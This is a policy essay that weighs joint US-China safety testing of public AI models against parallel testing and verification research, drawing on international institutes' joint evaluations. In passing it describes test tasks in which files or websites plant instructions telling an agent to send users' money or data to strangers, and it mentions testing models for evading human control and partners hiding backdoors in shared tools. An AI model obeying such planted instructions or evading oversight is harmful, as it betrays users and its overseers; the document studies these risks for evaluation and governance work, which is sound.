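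The committees were investigating commercial adoption rather than diplomacy, but their findings give critics a good argument against a joint test. The committees warn that Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and a few hundred questions about fraud and falsehoods would be an ordinary evaluation. If a joint report found no serious problem in Qwen, Alibaba's sales staff could quote it to cautious customers who would take it for official approval. The report could state that the result was not a certification, but the sales staff would probably leave that out. American developers could use a clean result in the same way, particularly in countries that want to stay on good terms with both governments.

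Chinese skeptics fear that a joint safety test would legitimize American pressure. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned before the September summit that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) links this warning to a July speech in which Xi said that humans must always control AI but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Chinese writers also suspect the motives of American companies. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged American laboratories to slow their most advanced work, China Daily called the idea a "self-serving bid for profit". In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes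 AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

Yuyuan Tantian was writing about talks, but a joint test might worry it more, because a team that wrote most of the questions would have a lot of influence over which models failed. The House committees want to penalize Chinese companies that copy American models, and a joint finding against DeepSeek would help them.

The American and Chinese complaints are in tension, though. If either government could use the results to condemn the other's products, joining would carry some risk and so would be a better signal of sincerity than American critics think.

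### The harder demands

McGuire would accept a narrow dialogue on safety but wants Washington to combine it with "maximum pressure". He would close the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle advanced American chips, which he estimates could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Beijing would then have reason to want limits on American AI, and to fear reprisal if it broke its own promises. By the same reasoning, he would worry that officials come to value joint testing as a friendly exercise and postpone new controls to protect it. Xiao's request that governments avoid new restrictions just before a meeting suggests how this could happen.

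Some of the harder demands are less confrontational. The research group Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year, according to The Korea Times. American officials could press Beijing to get the other five to do so. Published results would help show whether the companies had looked for dangers before release, which testing a downloaded file would not. But American officials might not bother to ask if they already had a joint test to announce.

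Evaluators' time is also limited. A former State Department AI diplomat, writing in Just Security, wants the American government to test Chinese models much faster and cites a recent joint assessment with Britain as proof that it can. The American office is small, and staff who spent a month agreeing on questions with a Chinese team would have less time to test Chinese models.

A narrow test would let each government avoid some awkward subjects. Beijing would rather not discuss distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers, which American agencies say Chinese companies have used to copy American systems. Washington might be glad to keep closed models out of the talks. Chinese officials could reasonably ask about the break-in at Hugging Face and about a government health data portal in Australia, which the Australians say an OpenAI agent breached, as VOA reported.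 A program devoted to public models would give them little occasion to raise either incident, although how much such models reveal about closed ones is disputed.

There is little evidence so far that talks have displaced pressure. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation campaigns. Twelve days later, Bessent announced that the two countries had established an AI dialogue (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The order against DeepSeek products followed in October. But the record is short, and a joint test with a published schedule might make each side more reluctant to upset the other than an occasional meeting does.

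### Testing as a substitute for commitments

Joint testing can easily lead to more testing instead of limits on AI. Developers release new models every few weeks, and each release would justify another round, so the two governments could keep producing reports without ever discussing a limit. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times before the September summit that the stalemate over the talks might mean few if any guardrails on AI, an outcome that "likely suits both Trump and Xi just fine". He was describing what happens when the governments don't talk, but a testing program that never led to limits would leave the two leaders in the same position, with better publicity.

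Delay appeals to each government for different reasons. McGuire thinks Beijing believes it can close the eight-month gap, and if so, it has a strong reason to avoid limits until it catches up. Washington could use the delay to extend its lead. Some US officials also doubt that commitments are possible. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, said of agreements with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If his view prevailed, joint testing would never lead to the commitments it is supposed to prepare for.

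Some skeptics would be content with that. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports continuing talks and voluntary norms, but warns that they could turn into binding limits that only one side respects. It cites the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated on an enormous scale. Countries that obeyed the convention did not expect this. A joint test involves no promise to break, but American officials could be similarly misled if they came to treat regular testing as proof of Chinese restraint. R Street wants any exercise of this kind to stop short of an agreement, while McGuire eventually wants an enforceable agreement and thinks friendly contact alone will not produce one.

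So far, AI talks between the two governments have had too few rounds. The 2024 talks stopped after one meeting, and about two years passed before the governments agreed to resume them. Asia Society expects the gap between expertise and authority to make it hard to turn even politically endorsed talks into a lasting process. Endless testing is still possible, but it would require more persistence than either government has shown. Supporters could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance what should follow the second or third round, and by when. Loke and Casper give no dates for the steps in their plan, so a critic could never say that it had failed.

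### The reply that the test is for learning

Supporters can accept the arithmetic about signals but call it irrelevant, because they do not need a joint test to prove that the other government is sincere. They want to find out how the other side tests models, which dangers it looks for and how competent its evaluators are, and they could learn some of this even from an insincere partner. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials have made this argument about the official talks, saying that they give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Sun Chenghao says something similar about the proposed system for reporting AI incidents. He thinks it requires the two countries to admit a shared vulnerability but not to trust each other first, and the same could be said of a joint test.

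Some supporters would go further and defend a test that is only theater. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement and might "just need to create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. A visible test might give cautious officials and researchers permission to talk. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) similarly says that a leaders' summit could serve for symbolic announcements or as a catalyst for more dialogue. It is hard to tell in advance whether an event will lead to more dialogue or remain symbolic.

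The learning argument is a good answer to the charge that a test that requires little of either government reveals nothing, because the teams could still learn about each other's methods. But its strength depends on how much they would learn. Each government can already test a public model alone, so joint testing mainly adds what the partner chooses to disclose, which would not be much if the teams kept their best methods private. Senator Richard Blumenthal, speaking of talks in general, warned in Semafor's *Debatable* that an AI channel with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property. A joint test careful enough to leave little to steal would also limit what the teams could learn from each other.

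The argument also doesn't address the other charges. Even if the two teams had met only to learn, a clean result would still help sell a model, and officials could still use the exercise to avoid harder questions. If learning were the real purpose, the governments could run the test without a summit announcement and let the evaluators publish a technical report months later. Their willingness to do it on those terms would be a fair test of the claim, but neither government has had to face that test.

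Supporters also want the learning from joint testing to serve a later purpose, usually an agreement that both sides can check. Skilled Chinese evaluators would make such an agreement easier to design, but an American official could not tell from their skill whether the Chinese government intends to keep it. To judge that, the official would need evidence that China was willing to make a significant sacrifice, and joint testing requires little sacrifice.

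## The case for separate tests or for starting with verification research

Some people who want American and Chinese experts to talk about AI safety would start by having each country run its own tests and compare notes, rather than having them test a model together. Others would start with verification research, meaning work on tools that could one day show whether a country is keeping an agreement. Both groups think their approach would carry less risk or do more good, but hardly anyone in either group opposes joint tests outright.

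### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues make the most careful argument about risk, listing four things that could go wrong when rivals do technical safety research together. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, because some methods that make a system safer also make it more useful. It might help the rival more than the country that shares its knowledge. It might expose secrets unrelated to AI, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. And it might let a hostile partner do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

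They then assess how serious these risks are in four kinds of work, and judge verification research and protocols to be less challenging for rivals than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification research is a good place to start because a verifier usually checks something that the other side already claims. A method for confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model would probably not help anyone build a better one. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty. Its members let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knows in advance how much the others will see.

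Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Rivals can write them without giving much away because they are mostly recording what both already know. The main danger is that countries and companies tend to use standards bodies to advance their own interests. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese organizations have sometimes done this, though such cases are the exception.

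Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster, is riskier because a partner could use it for harmful work or tamper with it. Evaluations are risky mainly because elicitation methods could also improve the rival's systems, and because a joint exercise may require each side to give the other privileged access to its test systems.

### What remains of the risks when the model is public

Bucknall and colleagues judge evaluations as one broad category, which includes testing unreleased models for weapons-related skills. Testing whether a public model will help with fraud is a much milder case, and most of the risks are smaller.

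They already consider evaluations unlikely to advance the frontier directly. They mention that developers chase high scores on difficult tests, but this side effect would be welcome if the test measured how reliably a model refuses to help with fraud. Secrets are also less of a problem. A realistic question about getting past a bank's identity checks might reveal something about those checks, but the teams could leave such questions out. Each team would work on its own machines, so the teams would share only the question files and the scoring code, which each side can read before using.

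The risk of helping a rival's AI is harder to remove. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that this risk may not arise when the capability under test is not sensitive, but that seems too optimistic, because tools and prompts that help a model plan a long scam could also help it plan a long cyberattack. Using only publicly known prompts would mostly remove the risk.

With those precautions, a joint fraud test might be safer than some verification research. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that designing verification tools for AI chips could require deep knowledge of each side's hardware. Inspectors who visit a data center to count chips could also learn about its security systems. Worse, a partner could hide a flaw in the verification tool and use it years later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues rank whole fields, so a routine project in a field they consider risky can still be safer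 than an ambitious one in a field they consider safe.

The researchers say their ranking does not mean rivals should avoid cooperating on evaluations. They suggest that rivals could write benchmarks together and study what makes evaluations unreliable, such as a model having seen the test questions during training. Rivals could also test the monitoring systems that surround a model, which the researchers think would avoid some of the risks of testing the model itself. Cooperation could be especially useful for testing models in several languages, because that requires knowledge of several cultures.

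They also chose not to study the specific benefits of cooperating in each area. Their analysis therefore helps a government decide which projects are safer, but it cannot show that verification research is a better use of the first year of contact than a joint test.

### Improving safety in parallel

Sheehan's argument depends less on risk. In a July 2026 Carnegie Endowment commentary, he calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Even the leading scientists in both countries do not know how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful. Sheehan thinks that until they do, it matters far more that each country gets better at building AI safely than that both do the same things. He expects governments to make the most important decisions at home, out of national and political self-interest, and treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

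Sheehan still wants regular contact, partly because each side has something to learn. American researchers have more experience with the safety of the most advanced models, and could discuss how to test whether a model can help discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. China has more experience regulating AI, including a system that requires developers to register and test models. Sheehan does not want the United States to copy that system, which conflicts with American ideas about free speech, but he thinks Americans could learn from how it works. He also doubts the American lead in safety testing will last.

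The other reason for contact is that ignorance makes the race more dangerous. Leaders who know nothing about the other country's tests and safeguards will tend to assume that it has given up on safety to win. The people who run the tests could correct that assumption by explaining them, even if neither government changed its policy.

Sheehan does not discuss joint tests, but his argument gives the two countries little reason to insist on the same questions. Different questions may even be better. If an American team tested whether a model helps with cyberattacks while a Chinese team looked for dangerous answers to questions in Chinese, they would probably find more faults than two teams working through one agreed list. But each side would find the other's results harder to interpret, and Sheehan wants the two countries to understand each other's safety work.

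The United States also has a practical reason to improve its own testing first. Asia Society notes that many American agencies, including CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, could contribute, but none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, let alone for diplomacy with China. Until the government settles who does its own testing, it will struggle to promise testers to a foreign partner. The Straits Times reported that Bessent expects the two countries to exchange best practices, which is closer to Sheehan's approach than to a joint test.

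The weakness of working in parallel is that it depends on each government seeing safety as in its own interest. If Beijing or Washington decided that a particular safeguard was too burdensome, the other would know about the danger but have no agreement to appeal to. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

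Separate testing already happens, but it has so far produced little that the two sides could compare. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, about three weeks after its release in June 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) had already tested 15 Chinese models, including four earlier GLM models, and rated two of the 15 high-risk. But CAICT anonymizes most of the results it reports, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an article in the ChinAI newsletter. To run parallel tests, the two bodies would have to choose the same release and share its scores with each other.

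### Where testing ranks among possible subjects

If the two countries only compare notes, they could start with the subjects on which they already agree. Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison of policy and company documents gives some idea of how much they agree on evaluation compared with other topics. The researchers collected 430 relevant passages from 30 Chinese and 14 American documents and tagged each by the risk or governance method it discussed. Two of them then separately graded how far the countries agreed on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some overlap but also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to differing understandings or emphases.

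Agreement was strong on the danger of unreliable systems. Among governance methods, it was strongest on using AI to improve safety and on bringing different groups together for consultation. Agreement was only "moderate" on model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing and watermarks for AI-generated content, and weak on liability, disclosure rules and controls on data or computing power.

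Both countries wanted developers to test models before and after release, and both wanted standard methods, but they differed over what to test for. Chinese evaluations concentrated more on politically sensitive content, and American policy on capabilities that could threaten national security. Both covered chemical hazards, but the Chinese think tank's benchmark put hazardous chemicals in the same category of forbidden content as gambling and pornography, while President Biden's executive order focused more on how much AI would add to what people could already do with the internet.

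In a joint test, this difference could lead the two teams to score the same answer differently. Suppose a model explains how to make a dangerous substance by repeating what is in a standard textbook. A Chinese evaluator might fail the answer because the content is forbidden, while an American might pass it because it gives a criminal nothing new. Tests on fraud would probably cause fewer such disputes, though the teams would still have to decide whether a convincing fake invoice, for example, counts as help with fraud.

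The grades are less exact than they look. The researchers resolved their disagreements by discussion and did not formally measure how consistently they had tagged the passages. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's now-revoked order. A new study might well find less agreement on evaluations because Washington's policy has changed, or more because Beijing has started paying attention to dangerous capabilities. The researchers already saw a little convergence in 2024.

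Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that the subjects on which the countries agree may not be the ones most worth discussing. They do not recommend delaying testing, however. They want the two governments to use official talks to discuss which dangerous capabilities to test for, and to hold separate discussions on technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, restricted to the safety of commercial products. A joint test of a public model for fraud would fit the second proposal well. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both this study and the analysis of the four risks, so they are not independent assessments. Their conclusions are compatible if the governments discuss sensitive tests in general terms and work jointly only on ordinary ones.

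### The argument for starting with verification

People who want to begin with verification research are looking further ahead, to an international agreement on AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether such an agreement is politically possible may depend on whether governments can check that others are keeping it. A joint test of a public model would do little to help them check, since a serious agreement would probably cover things that neither side publishes.

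Verification research also needs to start early. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), most of the research problems were getting little or no attention in early 2025. Researchers have to assume that a government might organize its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and AI developers to deceive an inspector, and ordinary commercial security products were not built to withstand that. Funding was also small. Research on one proposal, for building guarantees into chips, received $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced a further $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) likewise concludes that countries would have to solve several open technical problems before they could show each other that their AI systems comply with a rule.

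Ben Harack, a researcher at Oxford, thinks some verification is already possible. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) relies on techniques that let someone run a program on private data and prove the result without revealing the data. For example, if a Chinese developer said it had kept dangerous biological information out of a model's training data, American and Chinese experts could read and approve a program that searches for such information. The developer would run the program on its data, using chips that can prove which program ran. The Americans would receive the result and the proof, but not the data.

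In a recent demonstration of this idea, the British AI Security Institute, the American company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected code together and ran it on data that each organization wanted to keep private. Harack thinks current technology is probably good enough to check commercial models, but he would not count on it to protect state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

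For those cases he suggests adding a secure data center that both countries oversee. A developer's hardware would record cryptographic fingerprints of its computations as they happened, and the developer would later bring the underlying data to the center. The fingerprints would show that the developer had brought the right data, and approved programs would check whether the computations had followed the rules. Harack expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

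Starting with verification has its own risks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that describing how to catch cheating may also help people avoid being caught. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This should make hidden backdoors easier to find, but it would also let a future cheater study the system. A government can also fund verification research for years without agreeing to be verified, so the charge of theater applies here too.

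*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with strong Chinese participation, recommends a different order. It comes from the World Internet Conference, the organization behind the annual Wuzhen summit. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project, and its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Huawei. The report recommends beginning with exchanges on methods and joint evaluations, then gradually exploring whether countries could accept each other's results. It puts verification on a separate track, which runs from reviewing developers' records, through checking how systems behave, to technical tools such as proofs from hardware. It suggests only that countries "explore" those tools.

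The recommendation is for all countries, not specifically the United States and China, and its contributors do not claim to speak for the Chinese government. But it suggests that influential people in China find joint evaluation easier to start with than technical verification. That would matter to an American official who favored starting with verification, which also needs a willing Chinese partner.

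The disagreement is partly a matter of emphasis. Bucknall and Loke both helped write the Oxford report on verification, and Loke and Casper called for a working group on open models in The Wire China. Harack, in turn, helped write the analysis of the four risks.

### Comparing the three options

| | What each side exposes | What each side learns | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test of a public model | Some of its methods and its testers' skill | Why two teams get different results from the same model | Hold back its best methods; a false score is easy to catch |
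| Parallel tests | Whatever it chooses to report | What the other side looks for and what it concludes | Report the good results and leave out the bad ones |
| Verification research | Possibly details of its chips and data centers | Whether anyone could check a future promise | Hide a flaw in the tool, or never accept the checks |

Parallel tests are the safest option, but they can teach little. If an American team reported that a public model helped with 12 percent of its fraud questions, and a Chinese team reported 18 percent on its own questions, readers could not tell from two short reports why the results differed. The Chinese questions may have been easier for the model to answer, the prompts may have been more persuasive, or the Chinese team may have counted more kinds of answers as help. In a joint test, the teams could go through the answers one by one to find the reason. They could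 get some of the same benefit from parallel tests by publishing their questions and methods in full, but that would expose nearly as much as a joint test.

False scores are easier to detect in joint or parallel tests of public models, because anyone with the model can repeat a test if the team has published its method. Repeating a test won't reveal that a team left out a different, embarrassing one, and such omissions are easier when each side decides alone what to report. In a joint test, the partners would have agreed on the questions beforehand, so a missing result would be obvious. Planting a flaw in a verification tool would be the most dangerous form of cheating, because the other side might rely on that tool for years.

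Verification research would contribute the most to a future agreement but the least in the near term, because a project on chips would teach governments nothing about the dangers of current open models. Comparing fraud scores would do little for a government that expects to negotiate limits on secret models in five years, beyond helping it get to know some of the people on the other side.

The two could be combined, because a public model is convenient for practicing verification. For example, the American team could write a set of fraud questions and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass. The Chinese team would run the questions on its own copy of the model, using a tool that hid the questions and returned only a score and a proof. The American team would run the same questions on its own copy, and the scores should match apart from small random differences. Then the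 Chinese team could swap in another model to test whether the tool detected the change. If the model were secret, the Americans could not independently check the tool's answer.

This exercise would expose little and help build something a later agreement could use, but it would be harder to arrange than an ordinary joint test. Harack's examples of chips that support this kind of protected computing come from Nvidia, and American export controls limit which Nvidia chips Chinese institutions can buy. The Chinese team would also have to trust the security of an American company's hardware, or the two sides would first have to agree on a substitute.

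## Does testing together produce shared methods and terms?

Supporters expect a joint test to give both sides common procedures and vocabulary. The closest evidence comes from the International Network, a group of AI safety institutes that includes the United States but not China. Its members published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. They managed to agree on methods, but this is only mildly encouraging for a test between the United States and China, because the members were friendly governments and rivals have more to hide from each other.

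The tests otherwise resemble what supporters want. The participants mostly used open-weight models and cared more about how to test than about the models' scores.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School arithmetic, reading comprehension, general knowledge in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking |
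| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain, Australia, EU AI Office, France, South Korea | Open and closed models, not named | Fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages, hacking |

### Three teams and a school arithmetic test

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. Their technical staff met weekly. They chose public question sets that they knew were probably too easy for the model, because they wanted to learn about the process of joint testing.

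One set, GSM8K, consists of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The model got 89.9 percent of the answers right in Singapore's test, 94.8 percent in Britain's and 96.4 percent in America's.

The teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different methods to extract the final number from them. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

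This is the clearest evidence in favor of joint testing. If each institute had published its score separately, a reader might have blamed the gap on the computers, the prompts or chance, and Singapore would have had little reason to look for a fault. But the teams looked for a fault because their scores differed, so they could have missed a mistake that all three had made. Teams that badly want to agree may also stop looking as soon as the scores match. The Network's account suggests registering methods in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results, which would help with both problems.

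The reading test was harder to settle. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the accompanying passage does not answer, so it can measure how often a model makes something up. The British team got a score of 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7, on a scale that rewards both finding the right answer and leaving out wrong material. No team had made a mistake, but the American team had spent more time improving its prompts and had asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the others had given basic instructions. The teams therefore reported the model's results under a range of prompting strategies.

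American and Chinese teams could probably repeat the arithmetic exercise easily, because code for marking school sums reveals nothing important. The reading exercise would be more awkward if its subject were sensitive. The team with the higher score would have to explain how it got better results from the model, and Bucknall and colleagues advise rivals to be careful about sharing that kind of knowledge. Without an explanation, the other team could not tell whether the higher score came from better prompting or a mistake.

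### What the teams carried into the next round

One round of joint testing can show that evaluators are able to fix their differences. They show that they are building a shared method if they start the next round with fewer differences. The February 2025 exercise provides some evidence that this happens. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the exercise's two parts.

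Singapore and Japan led a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2 27B. The participants translated questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards into ten languages, producing about 6,000 new prompts. Another AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese questions themselves to see whether a different computing setup would change the results.

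Britain led the other part, which tested Mistral Large's hacking skills. The participants used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and a set of 13,000 prompts that France developed internally. France let Britain run these prompts, which required much more trust than anything supporters of a joint test propose for the United States and China.

Having learned from the arithmetic test, the hacking teams this time agreed on all their prompts before they started and used the same software, Britain's Inspect. The Network reported that this sped up the review and saved time the teams might otherwise have spent reconciling their interpretations.

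In the language test, human reviewers found mistakes in the automatic grades and disagreed among themselves despite detailed guides. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic grader differed from the humans on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. In the July exercise, the participants used two automatic graders instead of one and kept the graders' verdicts off the main sheet to avoid influencing the human reviewers.

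These improvements are small, but each addresses a problem found in the previous round. They also continued despite a large change in who took part. The United States helped to lead the first exercise, only advised on the hacking analysis in the second and did not participate in the third. The July teams still used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built. This supports the claim that agreed procedures can outlast personal relationships, at least when the software is public.

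### The fraud test in nine languages

The July 2025 exercise was the Network's largest, with nine members taking part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarizes them. Part of the exercise tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information, which is close to what an American and a Chinese team might choose for a first test.

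The participants assembled 156 tasks for each of nine languages, about 1,400 in all, mostly by adapting public question sets. Each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as a fake email program. Some tasks came from a user who wanted something harmful, such as help finding a fake passport. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or website the agent had to read contained planted instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third kind was harmless but easy to do carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

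An agent passed a harmful task only by refusing it, and failed a harmless one if it refused. The larger, closed model passed 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open model passed 14 to 35 percent. Each result came from a single run, and the teams warned against reading much into small differences.

Two other models judged whether each agent had passed, based on the record of its actions. One disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23 percent of cases on average, and the other in about 28 percent. The judges were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than the humans in Mandarin. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and both judges treated the request as harmless. UK AISI concluded that such judges could not yet reliably replace people in assessing agents.

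In an American-Chinese test, scoring agents automatically could therefore produce hundreds of disputed answers unrelated to politics. The teams would need people to settle them, and people do not always agree either. The July participants disagreed about whether it was unsafe for an agent to unblock a website, or to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. They recommended deciding before the test what counts as a pass on ambiguous tasks. Most of the terms that caused trouble were similarly narrow, and a shared definition of "AI safety" might not have resolved the disagreement about the doctor.

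The published figures don't fully match, even though Singapore had given every team an annotation guide with an automatic calculator. Canada's section gives the larger model's pass rate in English as 57.1 percent, South Korea's as 59.5 and France's as 60. Australia's section reports that one judge disagreed with the humans on 45 percent of the fraud tasks and 65 percent of the privacy tasks in Mandarin, but the main report gives that judge's highest disagreement rate for any language as 41 percent. The likely reason is that teams treated answers differently when the humans had marked them as impossible to assess. The main calculation leaves these answers out, while the Australian section attributes its high rate for the privacy tasks partly to them.

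### Testing in Mandarin without China

Australia contributed the Mandarin section because no Chinese institution took part. Canada and Singapore contributed the Telugu and Hindi sections because India is not a member either. The Australian researchers found that the larger model refused far fewer harmful requests in Mandarin than in English. It passed 38 percent of the harmful fraud tasks in Mandarin, compared with 56 percent in English, and 17 percent of the harmful privacy tasks in Mandarin, compared with 34 percent in English.

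An American institute could therefore test a model in Chinese without any help from Beijing. A Chinese partner could still help, because many errors in this kind of test come from local detail. Singapore's translators replaced a Kenyan mobile payment service with an Indian one to make the Hindi tasks realistic. Canada's reviewers noticed that the models sometimes appeared safer in Farsi than in English, but concluded that they were just worse at using the tools in Farsi. The reviewers expected Farsi safety to decline as the models became more capable. A Chinese evaluator would know which frauds are common in China, which payment apps a criminal would use, and what a suspicious request looks like there. American evaluators could do the same for English.

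However, for 31 of the tasks in each language, participants in the July exercise drew on Agent-SafetyBench, a public set of test questions by researchers at Tsinghua University. The exercise therefore used American software and Chinese questions, although no American or Chinese institute took part. Much of the sharing of methods that supporters hope for already happens when researchers publish their work. A joint test would also let two teams work out why their results differed, which publication does not.

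### Faulty tasks and a moving score

Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking part of the July exercise. Of all the Network's work, this part is closest to the simplest version of an American-Chinese test, because each body ran the same two open models itself. They first used the same settings to check that their results were consistent, then each varied something different, such as the agent's instructions or the amount of text it could produce. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyze the results.

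Most of these settings made little difference. Doubling the amount of text allowed produced almost no extra successes. The choice of question set mattered most, because Cybench was much harder than Intercode.

The teams also found that problems in the test environment contributed to some failures. They searched the records of failed attempts on Intercode for signs of such problems, such as missing files or servers that did not respond, and found them in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. In one task, the instructions told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was really named "encrypt.py", and the teams found that this mistake made 4 of the 10 attempts fail. UK AISI suggests that evaluators consider leaving out tasks on which agents repeatedly run into such faults and fail.

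That decision can change a model's score considerably, even though the model has done the same thing. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, for a score of 40 percent. If faults affected 13 percent of its 60 failures, or about 8 tasks, leaving them out raises the score to 40 out of 92, or about 43 percent. If faults affected 40 percent of the failures, or 24 tasks, the score rises to 40 out of 76, or about 53 percent.

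The 53 percent figure is probably too high. Seah and colleagues note that agents could still solve the faulty tasks by other means, and their search could find only certain phrases. Dropping faulty tasks only when the model fails them is also unfair. If 10 of the 40 tasks it solved had faults too, then leaving out every faulty task gives 30 out of 66, or about 45 percent, though an evaluator could defend any of these figures.

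Suppose an American team scored a Chinese model's hacking ability at 53 percent and a Chinese team scored it at 40. The Americans might suspect the Chinese of hiding a danger, and the Chinese might suspect the Americans of exaggerating one. They could avoid this dispute by agreeing beforehand when to drop a task, which would reveal nothing about how either side gets the best out of a model. This is probably the easiest lesson from the Network's tests to share with rivals.

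The report also contradicts itself on the hacking results. Its detailed analysis says that the first model got worse when the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, and that the second did not. Its list of key findings says the opposite, and UK AISI's summary repeats the list. Outsiders cannot easily check which version is right by running the models, because the published account does not name them. An American-Chinese report would need to name its models, though both governments might find that uncomfortable.

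### From joint tests to written guidance

Adan and colleagues searched for another joint test and found none as of October 2026. The Network changed its name in late 2025 and turned to writing down what its members agreed on.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that member institutes agreed evaluators should say what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty and consider different languages. The members had not settled how much information to share when openness might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. If institutes from friendly countries find this difficult, American and Chinese institutes will find it harder.

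The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, finished its first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for a July meeting in Seoul. It advises outside evaluators on tests that a computer grades. Under this guidance, evaluators who want to compare models should always score the answers in the same way, but they may prompt the models differently to find out what each can do at its best. An American and a Chinese team could therefore share their scoring rules in full and keep some of their prompts private. They would have to disclose that they had kept prompts private, and they could not treat the resulting scores as a measure of the same thing.

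The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. The Network's most ambitious joint exercise, in July 2025, was entirely about agents, so it has yet to lead to common guidance. Members intended to take up agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

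It is also hard to tell how much of the guidance came from testing together. Some of it, such as checking automatic grades against human ones, matches what the joint tests found. But the members already had similar aims and capable staff, and they might have agreed on most of it by exchanging drafts. The document says it builds on existing guidance, most notably a publication by the US standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) said the consensus from a December 2025 meeting reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the Network. Chinese officials would have reason to question the Network's procedures if they were offered as a neutral starting point.

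Adan and colleagues raise a similar concern about who controls the tests. They recorded what each institute did in all three exercises and found that the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In July 2025 Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some based on scams that target users of a Kenyan phone company. Singapore ran them on its own software and scored them with its own instruments. Published records cannot show whether Kenya wanted a larger role. Canada, a rich country, had a role similar to Kenya's.

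This division of labor is efficient, but it would be unacceptable between Washington and Beijing because, according to Cai Cuihong, China would not join a framework defined by the United States alone. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead at least one subject, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models. Open weights provide that access. To share the lead, the American team might write the scoring rules for identity fraud and the Chinese team those for investment scams, and each would then have to apply the other's rules.

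### When the testers are competitors

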